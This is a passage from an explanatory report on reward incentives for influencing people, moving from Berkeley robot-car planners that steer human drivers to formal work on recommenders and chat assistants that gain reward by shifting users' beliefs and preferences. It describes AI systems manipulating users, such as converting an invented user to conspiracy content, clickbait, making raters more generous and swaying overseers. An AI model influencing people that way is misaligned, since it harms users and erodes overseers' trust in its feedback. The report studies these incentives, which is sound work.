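# What robot driving games teach about AI systems rewarded for changing people's beliefs and preferences

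## How does a robot car influence the driver next to it?

A driving game is a mathematical model of traffic in which each driver has their own aims and the result for each depends on what the others do. Roboticists use such models to plan how an autonomous car should move among human drivers. In 2016, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a simulated car a model of how the driver beside it would react. The planning software produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed and that changed what the other driver did. The car cut in front of people, who then braked. At a crossing, it rolled back a little, and they went first.

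A recommender system may be rewarded when a user clicks, and a chat assistant when a user approves of its answer. What people click or approve depends on what they believe and want, so either system might raise its score by changing those beliefs or wants, much as the car raised its score by changing another driver's speed. Formal analysis and experiments are needed to determine how far the comparison holds. This report covers the car first because its case is simple enough to work out by hand.

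### Objectives, policies and horizons

An objective, or reward function, is the numerical score that engineers build or train a system to maximize. For a car, it might add points for progress and subtract many more for a collision. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose an action based on what it has observed, such as "brake whenever the gap ahead is under ten metres". The horizon is the number of future steps whose reward counts. A myopic system counts only one step, so it would never slow down now to get a better gap three seconds later.

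There are two common ways to get from an objective to a policy. A planner uses a model, a set of equations that predict what will follow from each action, and searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted score. Reinforcement learning can work without these equations. The system acts, and a training procedure makes the actions that preceded high reward more frequent. The Berkeley car is a planner, so it can exploit only the human reactions that its model contains, while a learning system may stumble on a useful reaction that no engineer described.

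Influence here means a change that the system causes in a person's actions, beliefs or preferences, compared with a stated baseline situation. For example, a driver who brakes behind a merging robot car has slowed down compared with driving on an empty road, but perhaps not compared with driving on a road where another human merged at the same spot.

Most driving software does not represent the car's influence on other drivers. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the usual design as a pipeline in which one module predicts where the other cars will go and a second plans a path around them, treating them as moving obstacles whose paths cannot be changed. Cars designed this way are often too cautious. They wait for everyone else to pass before they merge, and they have no way to signal another driver to go first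 at a junction. Roboticists use the term "frozen robot" for a robot that stands still because the predicted paths of the people around it seem to leave no room.

### A merge worked by hand

Suppose a robot car would gain by moving into the next lane, where a human driver is slightly behind it. The robot can merge or wait, and the human can brake or hold speed. The payoffs below are invented, with the robot's number first and the human's second.

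| | Human brakes | Human holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot merges** | 3, −1 | −10, −10 |
| **Robot waits** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

A car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle predicts that the driver will keep holding speed whatever the car does, so only the right-hand column matters. Merging gives −10 and waiting gives 0, so the car waits.

Once the car has a model of the driver's reply, it can predict the result of each action. If the car merges, the driver gets −1 for braking or −10 for a crash, and so brakes. If the car waits, the driver gets −1 for braking or 0 for holding speed, and so holds speed. Each of these is the driver's best reply, the action that serves the driver best once the car's action is settled. The car gets 3 if it merges and the driver brakes, and 0 if it waits and the driver carries on, so it merges.

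This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader acts first, knowing that the follower will choose the best reply. The objective gives the robot no points for making anyone brake. In the bottom row, the robot gets nothing whether the driver brakes or holds speed. Braking helps the robot only when it merges, because braking opens the gap.

The driver ends up at −1 instead of 0. The robot decides to merge without considering their combined score, though the merge could be defended for raising that score from 0 to 2. The robot would still merge if braking made the driver lose 9 points, because the driver would still brake to avoid losing 10 in a crash.

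The outcome also depends on who moves first. If the human could commit first to holding speed, the robot's best reply would be to wait, and the human would keep a payoff of 0. Both outcomes (robot merges and human brakes; robot waits and human holds) are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its action alone. As the leader, the robot gets the equilibrium it prefers, but it needs to be fairly sure how the human will respond. If the human brakes only with probability *p*, merging is worth 3*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which beats waiting only when *p* is above 10/13, or about 77%.

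### The planner of 2016

On a real road the choices are continuous: how far to turn the wheel, how hard to press the pedal, ten times a second or so. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner for that setting. Write $x$ for the current positions, headings and speeds of both cars, $u_R$ for the robot's sequence of controls over the horizon and $u_H$ for the human's. $R_R$ and $R_H$ are the rewards that the robot and the human add up over the same horizon. The planner then solves one optimisation inside another:

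$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} \; R_R\big(x,\, u_R,\, u_H^*(x, u_R)\big)$$

$$u_H^*(x, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} \; R_H(x,\, u_R,\, u_H)$$

The second line is the human's best reply to a given robot plan. The first line is the plan that gives the robot the most reward when the human makes that reply. The problem has the same structure as the merging table, but with infinitely many rows and columns.

To search this space quickly the software needs to know how the robot's reward changes when its plan changes a little. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, her doctoral dissertation, derives the answer:

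$$\frac{d R_R}{d u_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}$$

The first term on the right is the direct effect of the robot's own movement. The second is what the robot gains or loses because the human reacts. A planner that treats people as moving obstacles effectively sets the last factor to zero, so it cannot plan to use the human's reaction.

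Computing that factor looks hard, since $u_H^*$ is itself the outcome of an optimisation. Sadigh's way round is to note that at the human's best reply the slope of $R_H$ with respect to $u_H$ must be zero. Differentiating this condition once more, now with respect to $u_R$, gives

$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\, \partial u_R}$$

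So if we can describe what the driver cares about, we can compute how the driver will respond to a small push in any direction.

The description came from driving data through inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the reward function that someone's behaviour appears to maximise. Sadigh assumed that a driver's reward is a weighted sum of a few hand-written features (distance from the edges of the road, position in the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading, and closeness to the other car). She also assumed that drivers are noisily rational, meaning that a trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its reward. The software looked for the weights that made the recorded driving most likely. The recordings came from one person, who drove in a simulator among several autonomous cars on precomputed routes.

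A full game between two drivers who do not know each other's rewards is far too expensive to solve, and Sadigh doubts that it would describe people well anyway, since people do not compute equilibria on the way to work. Her planner rests on four main simplifications:

- There are only two cars in the interaction, one robot and one human.
- The horizon is short. The planner works out a few steps, executes the first, and then plans again from the new position.
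- The human replies but does not lead. The planner assumes that the driver correctly anticipates the robot's plan over the horizon and makes the best of it, without trying to change it.
- The human's reward is fixed. The software estimates it once, beforehand, and applies it to everyone.

Sadigh acknowledges that this model of the human driver would work badly in adversarial situations, but she bet that it is good enough for ordinary traffic.

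The optimisation produced recognisable road behaviour. The car merged in front of a human to slow them down, or to reach its own goal sooner. It straddled two lanes so that the driver behind moved to a third. It backed up slightly at an intersection, and the other driver took this as an invitation to go. The program contained no signals and no representation of communication, although a human driver would call the reversing a signal. Reversing worked because it made crossing first the human's best reply. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues compares the two kinds of planner in the merging case. The one that models the human as an obstacle merges behind, while the one that models the human's reply merges ahead and relies on the human to brake.

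### Ten drivers in a simulator

A planner that steers a simulated human might only be exploiting its own model, so the Berkeley group tested real people. Sadigh reports that ten participants (two women and eight men, all with a licence and at least two years' experience) drove a car in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the robot's objective rewarded speed and avoiding collisions, much like the human reward learned earlier. In the experimental condition, the researchers added a term that rewarded a particular effect on the human.

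In the highway test, the added term was the negative of the human's squared speed, so the robot was rewarded when the human drove more slowly. The robot merged in front of participants, and their squared speed was significantly lower than in the control condition (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001). A second test rewarded the robot for the human's sideways position. By occupying two lanes, the robot got participants to move towards whichever side the reward favoured (F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001, with both directions differing from the control). In the third test, at an intersection, significantly more participants crossed first when the robot was rewarded for them doing so (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001).

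These effects are large for such a crude model. Its reward function came from one person's driving, yet it predicted ten other people well enough to influence them in the intended direction. Participants slowed down in the highway test, but their speeds did not match those of the simulated driver who followed the model perfectly. The sample was also small, nobody could get hurt, and each interaction was brief.

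The researchers gave the robot an objective that rewarded it for slowing people down or shifting them sideways, but they did not specify how it should do this. Only the manoeuvre it used on the ten drivers was emergent, so the study does not show that a robot would learn to influence people without being given that objective.

The stronger claim, that a robot will influence drivers without being asked to, needs a robot whose objective covers only its own progress. Sadigh and colleagues (2016) reported such a case, in which the car merged in front of a human driver to reach its own goal faster. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the journal version that combines the 2016 driving work, found that a robot that planned for the driver's responses was more efficient than one that treated the person as a moving obstacle. The paper separates this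 result from tests in which the robot aimed for a chosen effect on the driver. That separation should be kept, because only the efficiency result bears on systems that nobody has asked to influence anyone.

### Nudging a driver to find out how they drive

Using one set of weights for all drivers is the weakest of the simplifications. An aggressive driver will not brake for a merging car, and a driver looking at a phone may not see it. In the merging table, such a driver makes *p* small, and the confident leader crashes.

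Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, let the car find out. The planner keeps a belief, a probability for each type of driver it might be facing, and updates the belief from what the driver does. If an attentive driver would probably have braked just now and a distracted one would not, then braking raises the probability of "attentive". The objective gets a new term,

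$$H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

where $H(b)$ is the entropy of the belief, a standard measure of uncertainty, and $r_{\text{goal}}$ stands for the ordinary driving reward, including the avoidance of collisions. The researchers set the weight $\lambda$ by experiment.

Suppose the car's estimate gives even odds that a driver is attentive or distracted, so the entropy is 1 bit. If something the driver does moves the odds to nine to one, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, and the new term rewards the car for the difference. But if both types would behave identically, as they do on a clear road with nobody near them, the car learns nothing from watching and the term adds no reward. The car gets more reward by creating a situation in which the two types would act differently, so it edges into the driver's lane, brakes lightly in front of them, or inches into the intersection.

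In the test, eight people aged 21 to 26 drove attentively in some runs and played a game on a mobile phone in others. Some runs used an active car, which probed the driver, and others used a passive car, which only watched. Across both kinds of car, the software's average probability for "attentive" was 0.66 when the driver was attentive and 0.34 when the driver was distracted. The active car's estimates were more accurate for both kinds of driver. The driving reward limited the probing, so when the driver turned out to be distracted, the car went back to its own lane, braked less hard, or stopped and even reversed at the intersection.

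This is a different kind of influence, because the driver's braking is useful to the car only for what it reveals about the driver's style. The driver is briefly alarmed and loses some speed so that the car can learn this. Sadigh and colleagues had not tested whether people would accept that. They also assumed that a driver's style stays the same during the interaction, though they note that probing could make a defensive driver aggressive. The car would then be changing the style it was trying to measure.

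### When the driver can push back

The most direct criticism of the leader-follower planner came from Fisac and colleagues, including Sadigh, Sastry and Dragan, who co-wrote the 2016 papers. They object that the planner reverses the older mistake. The pipeline design made the car accommodate a human who never reacts, and the new planner expects the human to accommodate a car whose plan is fixed. It also requires the human to predict that plan exactly, which is realistic only over very short periods. The car can then be too aggressive because its planner assumes everyone will give way.

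Their remedy is to plan on two levels. The upper level plays out a five-second game in ten half-second steps, using a simplified model of how cars move. The car still acts first in each step, but the human's action changes the situation in which the car chooses next, so each influences the other. The model also allows for a human who isn't perfectly rational, by making better actions more probable but worse ones still possible. The lower level plans only the next half second, in five steps, with realistic vehicle dynamics. It adds to its score the value that the upper level assigns to the position reached at the end of that half second, so the detailed plan accounts for some of what could happen later with little extra computation.

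In one simulation by Fisac and colleagues, the autonomous car comes up behind a slower human driver in the left lane. Its objective covers safety, progress, a preference for the left lane, a target speed slightly above the human's and a preference for being ahead. It has no term for which lane the human is in. The upper-level game still assigns a high value to the position directly behind the human, because a car there pressures the driver to move over. If the driver stays put, the car changes lanes and overtakes on the right. This familiar manoeuvre results from combining the preference for being ahead with a model of how people react to a car close behind them. Fisac and colleagues add that a better model of the game need not make the car pushier, because the designer can include other people's comfort in the objective, for instance by penalising the car for making them manoeuvre abruptly.

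Driving researchers have generally regarded influence on human drivers as a benefit. Sadigh's overview for engineers, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes cars that use this influence as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer, and extends the idea to whole road networks. Her group used reinforcement learning to route a fleet of autonomous cars so that human drivers, each looking for the quickest way home, would spread out across the roads and reduce congestion. The project was designed to influence drivers, toward a goal that most of them would share.

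*Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) sorts game-theoretic planners by type of road: highways, merges from a ramp, roundabouts, intersections without signals, and racetracks. Stackelberg games are still used for merging and overtaking. Other planners use Bayesian games, in which the car assigns probabilities to the kinds of driver it may have met, or level-*k* models, in which people think only a few steps ahead about each other's thinking. Lin and Tian still count realism and robust performance in varied traffic among the open problems. Another is that the computation in a game like that of Fisac and colleagues grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, so they limited theirs to two.

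The lesson to test on other systems is that an objective and a model of the person can together produce influence, without any instruction to influence anybody. The merging table shows that both are needed. The robot waits if it has no model of how the driver will respond. It also waits if it has the model but no reason to be in the other lane (−1 in place of the 3). In either case, an engineer reading the objective would find no line about manipulating drivers.

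However, the cars changed only what people did. The driver's reward function was fixed in all of these planners, whether it was known or estimated during the drive, so nothing the robot did could change what the driver wanted.

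## When does an objective reward changing what a person believes or wants?

Unlike the drivers in these planning models, someone who uses a news feed or chat assistant every day for a year may come to want different things, partly because of what the system showed them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the standard mathematics of sequential decisions to cover this case.

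The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in some state and the system takes an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the system collects a reward. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, written $\theta$, and call the result a dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP:

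$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

- $S$ is the set of external states, such as the videos a user has already watched.
- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state is everything in a person that affects how they evaluate an outcome, including beliefs, preferences and moods.
- $A$ is the set of actions open to the system.
- $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ is the probability that the world moves to $s'$ and the person to $\theta'$ after action $a$.
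- $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ is the reward function of a person in state $\theta$. There is one for each $\theta$, and two of them can score the same event differently.

$T$ matters most because it lets the system's action change $\theta$. An ordinary MDP is a DR-MDP in which $\Theta$ has a single member. The model used by the Berkeley car that probed drivers falls between the two, since it had several types of driver but no way for a driver to change type. Unlike the driving game, the DR-MDP gives the person no moves of their own, so they cannot notice what the system is doing and act to stop it.

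Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available method for learning rewards would return when applied to the person as they are now. Such methods mix up things we normally keep apart. They may infer that people who click on clickbait like it, or that a poor chess player is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count learning a new fact, or no longer wanting breakfast after eating it, as a change of reward. They would prefer to model beliefs separately, as part of $s$. But that requires a method that can separate beliefs from preferences, and the designer must still choose an objective that a system cannot raise by making the person's beliefs worse.

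### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the paper's main example, a system can show a user named Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob starts in a "natural" state, in which he dislikes such content. Showing it to him puts him in an "influenced" state, in which he likes it, and doing nothing returns him to the natural one. Carroll and colleagues use the same mathematical structure for a second example, about a fitness assistant, with these payoffs per step:

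| Bob's state when he scores the step | System shows the content | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural** | −100 | 10 |
| **Influenced** | 100 | −100 |

To find the best policy we need to know which Bob does the scoring. The obvious choice is the Bob who exists at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

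Here $H$ is the horizon and $\theta_t$ is the person's state at step $t$. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly maximise something close to this objective, because the reward at each step is usually a click or another sign of engagement, which depends on the user's state at that step.

If the system shows Bob conspiracy content at every step, natural Bob scores the first step at −100. He has changed by the second step, and he scores that step and every later one at 100. The total over $H$ steps is $-100 + 100(H-1)$, compared with $10H$ if the system does nothing throughout.

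| Horizon | Always show | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

When the horizon is three steps or longer, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. This threshold would be the same if doing nothing earned 0 instead of 10. As with the merging car, the objective has no term for the effect on the person. The system gains from Bob's new state only because he then gives higher scores.

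A defender of real-time reward could accept all this and still see nothing wrong, since Bob dislikes only one video, enjoys everything after it, and so may be better off. Carroll and colleagues reply that this defence adds up scores from two different states as if they were on one scale, though nobody has shown that they are. They also consider the suggestion that natural Bob, if he truly objects, should report a penalty that grows with the horizon and is large enough to outweigh everything his later self would enjoy. Influenced Bob could then inflate his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

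In another of the paper's examples, the influence is harder to defend. Suppose a person in state A scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while in state B the scores are 25 and 20. Influence moves the person to B, and leaving them alone returns them to A. In both states, the person prefers being left alone by 5 points. Over two steps starting in A, leaving them alone earns 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing them once and then stopping earns 0 + 25 = 25. Real-time reward favours an action the person rejects in both states, because they give higher scores in B. A system would also earn more reward if it made its users more generous raters.

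### No policy that suits both Bobs

Bob's case differs from that last one because his two selves disagree. If natural Bob scored every step, including the steps at which he would be a conspiracy theorist, the best policy would be never to show the content. If influenced Bob scored every step, the best policy would be always to show it. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best under all the reward functions that the person could come to have. Write $V_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ when the person in state $\theta$ scores every step. The DR-MDP is ambiguous if no policy $\pi$ satisfies

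$$V_\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V_\theta(\pi') \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Each possible self judges the entire course of events.

The fitness assistant example is mathematically the same as Bob's case, with "nudge" in place of "show the content" in the table above. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. If the assistant nudges her to exercise, she becomes energised and is glad of the nudges, but while she is tired she doesn't want them. Siding with natural Bob because the system produced the other Bob would mean siding with tired Diana too, but many people would side with energised Diana, or at least hesitate. A general rule that looks only at the states, actions and rewards must treat the two cases alike, so anyone who thinks they deserve different answers has to bring in information that the model lacks.

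An ordinary MDP can model this problem if $\theta$ is included in the state, but someone must still choose a rule for scoring whole histories. Carroll and colleagues prove that once that rule is chosen, there is an ordinary MDP with exactly the same best policies (the proof stores the full history in the state and gives the entire score as reward at the end). An engineer who puts $\theta$ in the state and lets the reward depend on its current value has chosen real-time reward, one of eight candidate objectives the paper compares, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice.

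### Influence compared with what?

People change without any help from machines, so a definition of influence needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system has an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which it does nothing at every step. Write $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ for the sequence of cognitive states a person passes through. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over such sequences under inaction, $P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$. A policy $\pi$ influences the person's reward if

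$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an influence incentive if this inequality holds for every policy that is best under the objective.

This definition is narrower than the one that suits cars because it ignores actions. A driver who brakes for a merging robot but still wants the same things has not been influenced in this sense. The definition is wider in another respect, because keeping someone the same can count as influence. If a user would have lost interest in gambling but the system's recommendations sustain that interest, the user's sequence of states differs from the natural one.

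The word "every" makes the test strict. If doing nothing earned Bob's system 0 per step, both policies would total 0 at a horizon of two. There would then be no influence incentive, because influence and doing nothing would both be optimal.

The definition also covers influence that is only a side effect. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for behaving as randomly as possible, and random behaviour also unsettles the people who see it. Every best policy then changes those people, so there is an influence incentive, even though the system gains nothing from the change. Under earlier definitions, based on causal diagrams of the training setup, this would have counted as an accident. Carroll and colleagues chose the wider definition because they doubt that accidental influence is reliably harmless. The drawback is that the same label covers both user tampering, in which changing the person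 is a means to more reward, and cases where the change is a by-product.

The weakest part is the inaction policy, because a news feed has to show something, whereas a car can just stay in its lane. Carroll and colleagues use ordinary news as the default in their clickbait example because they reason that a feed ranked by upvotes would probably show it, but they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. With a different default, the same feed could count as influencing its users more, less, or not at all.

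### Three effects of a longer horizon

Bob's system leaves him alone at a horizon of two and converts him at three, which might suggest that short horizons are safe. Researchers had disagreed for years about whether they are, and Carroll and colleagues trace the disagreement to three separate effects, which can work against each other.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If persuading someone of a view takes twenty conversations, a system trained over only ten at a time can never finish, so training cannot reward it for succeeding. The same limit rules out good influence that takes too long, such as teaching someone a difficult concept.

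A longer horizon also gives the system more time to make up the reward it loses by influencing someone. In Bob's case, compared with doing nothing, the system loses 110 on the first step (−100 instead of 10) and gains 90 on each later step, so it needs two later steps to come out ahead. Carroll and colleagues call the initial loss the opportunity cost.

The last effect is the opposite, because some influence increases reward immediately but reduces it later. An objective with a short horizon doesn't count the later reduction, so lengthening the horizon makes that influence less rewarding.

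The same kind of influence can show all three effects. In one of the paper's constructed cases, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. At a horizon of one, the system cannot change the person at all. From two to five it can, but it earns more by doing nothing. At six, influence totals 10 against 6 for doing nothing, and it stays ahead up to a horizon of 15, where the totals are 19 and 15. At 16 the totals are 15 and 16, and doing nothing earns more from there on. Carroll and colleagues also build an artificial case in which influence is best at every odd horizon and doing nothing is best at every even one. They don't expect to see this in practice, but it shows that longer horizons are neither always worse nor always better.

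### What Theorem 1 proves

For one class of cases the long-run answer is definite. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP "2-reward" if it meets these conditions:

- There are exactly two cognitive states, $\theta_N$ (natural), in which the person starts, and $\theta_I$ (influenced).
- Nothing is left to chance. Each action has one certain result.
- The person moves to $\theta_I$ only if the system takes a particular influence action in a particular state that it is able to reach.
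- The person can never go back.

Let $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns in the very long run, starting from external state $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$. Let $s_0$ be the starting state, $s'_I$ the state just after the influence action, and $\Pi_N$ the set of policies that never influence the person. Theorem 1 concerns any 2-reward DR-MDP with finitely many states and actions. If there is a policy $\pi$ for which

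$$\bar r(\pi, s'_I, \theta_I) \;-\; \max_{\pi_N \in \Pi_N} \bar r(\pi_N, s_0, \theta_N) \;>\; \epsilon$$

for some positive $\epsilon$, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. In words, if the system can earn more per step from the changed person than it could ever earn from the unchanged one, then with enough time the best policy is to change them.

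The proof formalises the arithmetic of Bob's case. It constructs a policy that takes the shortest route to the state where influence is possible, influences the person, and then earns as much reward as it can from the influenced person. This may lose a lot of reward at first, but the loss is a fixed amount $C$, while the later advantage grows by more than $\epsilon$ per step on average. Once $\epsilon H$ is well above $C$, no policy that leaves the person alone can earn as much reward. If changing someone loses 1,000 units of reward and then brings in an extra 0.1 per step, the gain makes up for the loss after about 10,000 steps.

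That example also shows that the theorem guarantees little about any particular product. It doesn't specify how long is long enough, and it concerns the best policy, which training may never find. It also counts future rewards at full value, whereas many training methods give later rewards less weight, which limits the total gain from influence. If that limit is below $C$, the change is never worthwhile. The theorem also assumes that a person has only two states of mind and can't go back to the first, but people have more than two and do go back. It doesn't cover Bob, because doing nothing restores him, though the calculation in his case gives the same result.

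Designers can still use the inequality to ask whether some version of the user would yield more reward per step than the present one, perhaps by being easier to please, easier to predict, or less likely to stop using the system. If so, a long enough horizon gives the system an incentive to change the user in that way.

### Clickbait, or influence in a single step

A horizon of one rules out everything in Theorem 1 but still leaves some influence. Carroll and colleagues model a feed that can show ordinary news or clickbait. A trusting user engages more with clickbait, but it disappoints them, and they engage less with everything afterwards.

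In an example with invented payoffs, a trusting user is worth 2 when the feed shows news and 3 when it shows clickbait, and a disillusioned user is worth 0. A system that maximizes payoff over one step shows clickbait. Over two steps, opening with clickbait gives 3 + 0 = 3 because it disillusions the user, while showing news both times gives 2 + 2 = 4, so the system no longer has a reason to open with clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons in its recommender partly to avoid clickbait.

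The best two-step plan is to show news and then clickbait, for a total of 2 + 3 = 5, because the disappointment comes after the last step that counts. It therefore matters how engineers implement the horizon. If a system maximises its total over episodes of fixed length, it can gain by showing clickbait at the end of each episode. If it instead plans two steps ahead, takes only the first step and then plans again, it never reaches a last step, and in this example it always shows news.

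Lengthening the horizon does not eliminate influence in general, either. A feed might be able to mislead users with headlines and also to build a compulsive habit in them. The habit takes weeks to form, so a one-step system would have no reason to create it. Engineers who lengthen the horizon to remove clickbait may give the system that reason. Carroll and colleagues present this as a hypothetical and say it remains an open empirical question whether deployed recommenders find such long-run strategies.

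### Would myopic training be safer?

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) argue for short horizons in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They consider a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict, for instance by driving away users whose clicks it predicts poorly. They argue that changing the audience improves only future performance, so a learner whose objective counts only present performance has no incentive to do it.

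Krueger and colleagues distinguish whether an incentive is present from whether it is hidden. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the score. It is hidden if the learner, however long it trained, would not pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Myopia hides the incentive without removing it. Engineers then don't need a complete list of the ways a system might manipulate people, which nobody could write, because hiding the incentive also covers the ones they failed to think of. Krueger and colleagues prefer a system with no incentive to change people's preferences to one with an incentive to preserve them, because people should remain free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

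On the other side, Carroll and colleagues give a clickbait example of one-step influence and cite others from Everitt and colleagues (2021) and from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), which proposes changing the objective so that a system does not use a person's state as a means to an end. Part of this dispute is about definitions. The clickbait feed is rewarded for the click, and its objective ignores the user's disillusionment afterward. Krueger and colleagues could accept the example and still maintain that a myopic learner has no incentive to *use* changes in people, though the distinction makes little difference to the disillusioned user.

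The argument for myopia has a more serious gap when the person gives the score after being changed. Suppose Bob watches one video and then rates it. If the system shows him conspiracy content, he has already been influenced when he rates it, and he gives 100. If it does nothing, natural Bob gives 10. The objective therefore rewards converting Bob even at a horizon of one, because the influence and the resulting reward fall inside the same step. Carroll and colleagues make this point about objectives that score everything by the person's final state. They consider the standard way of training chat assistants, on ratings that people give after reading a reply, close to this kind of objective.

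Myopia also costs capability, since a one-step system cannot learn to accept a small loss now for a large benefit later. *MONA* (2025) proposes a way to keep some foresight. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The system still maximises the reward of a single step, but that reward has two parts,

$$r = r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The foresight comes from the overseer's judgement, and the training process never gets to reward a multi-step plan because it happened to work. A system trained like this has no reason to learn a long strategy that the overseer can't follow, since the strategy would bring no extra approval. *MONA* is open about the trade. It gives up some protection against cheating within a single step, which its method leaves in place, to get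 rid of cheating spread over many steps, on the view that the single-step kind is easier to deal with.

The proposal could help in both examples above. An overseer who knows that clickbait wears out a user's trust can subtract 2 from its immediate reward of 3, which leaves news with the higher score. An overseer who thinks Bob's conversion is no improvement adds nothing to the −100, so the system leaves him alone. But suppose the overseer estimates future prospects in clicks. Over the next two steps, influenced Bob is worth 200 and natural Bob 20, so an accurate estimate of the improvement is 180. Converting him then scores −100 + 180 = 80, against 10 for doing nothing, and the system again has the full long-horizon incentive to convert him. The protection therefore depends on the overseer judging by something other than the metric.

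The overseer also has beliefs and preferences, and the system's output is part of what they judge. A LessWrong investigation into when agents may be incentivized to manipulate people's beliefs starts from the view that a human can't give useful feedback on an agent's output if that output has no effect on their beliefs. It is hard to see how someone could assess work without forming beliefs from it. If the view is right, approval-based training can't eliminate the problem of single-step influence on the overseer and has to manage it instead.

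### Systems that are less myopic than they look

A system may also have a longer horizon than its engineers think. Krueger and colleagues found that adding an outer loop, which repeatedly copies the best-performing learners in a population, can reveal an incentive that stays hidden when each learner trains alone. Carroll and colleagues describe how a longer horizon can arise from ordinary retraining, without an outer loop of this kind.

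In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video by its predicted effect on how long the user would keep watching in that session. The system recommends the video $a$ with the highest $\hat Q(s, a)$, the predicted long-run result of recommending $a$ to a user in context $s$. The company records what happens, and engineers retrain the predictor on the new records. Reinforcement learning researchers call this cycle policy iteration. If the predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the policy that is best over the whole period the metric covers, even though the system chooses one video at a time and plans no sequence.

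Bob's payoffs show how the retraining cycle leads to that outcome. Suppose the metric is the total score over three steps, and the system starts out doing nothing, apart from an occasional random recommendation. If it randomly shows natural Bob a conspiracy video and then goes back to doing nothing, the three steps score −100, −100 and 10, a total of −190. Doing nothing throughout scores 30, so after the first retraining the system still leaves natural Bob alone. But if a random video has already converted Bob, showing him another video and then stopping scores 100, −100 and 10, a total of 10, while stopping immediately scores −100, 10 and 10, a total of −80. The retrained system therefore keeps showing conspiracy videos to Bobs who are already influenced.

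That changes the next batch of records. A random conspiracy video shown to natural Bob now leads to rewards of −100, 100 and 100, because the system follows it with more conspiracy videos. The total of 100 beats 30, so after the second retraining the system shows conspiracy content to every Bob, even though it never planned beyond the current recommendation.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of such a recommender may be best thought of as the longest horizon among its metrics. They add that long-run outcomes are hard to predict accurately, that a platform's users and content keep changing, and that real feeds filter and reorder the results before anyone sees them. Any of these could weaken the effect, but when they wrote in 2024, no one had studied by how much in practice.

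## Do recommender systems learn to shift their users?

Bob and his conspiracy videos are an invention, so they cannot tell us what happens on a real platform. Warnings about real feeds often run together three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Recommendations change what people believe or want. Researchers can test this by giving a random group of users a different feed and later comparing their beliefs with everyone else's.
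- The objective rewards changing people. This depends on how engineers define the reward and how users respond. A mathematical model can show it, if the model describes the users correctly.
- A deployed system has learned to change people because doing so brings reward. The evidence would have to show that the system recommends different things from those it would recommend if nothing it showed could alter anyone's preferences.

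The last claim implies the other two but doesn't follow from either of them. A feed of randomly chosen posts has no objective but may still change its readers, and a feed trained on clicks may never learn that angry readers click more.

### From posts to opinions to clicks

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, developed a way to check whether an objective could reward changing someone. They draw a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. It has nodes for the system's decision, for the utility (the reward that the system maximises) and for whatever else matters. An arrow into the decision stands for information that the system has when it chooses. A minimal diagram for a recommender needs three nodes:

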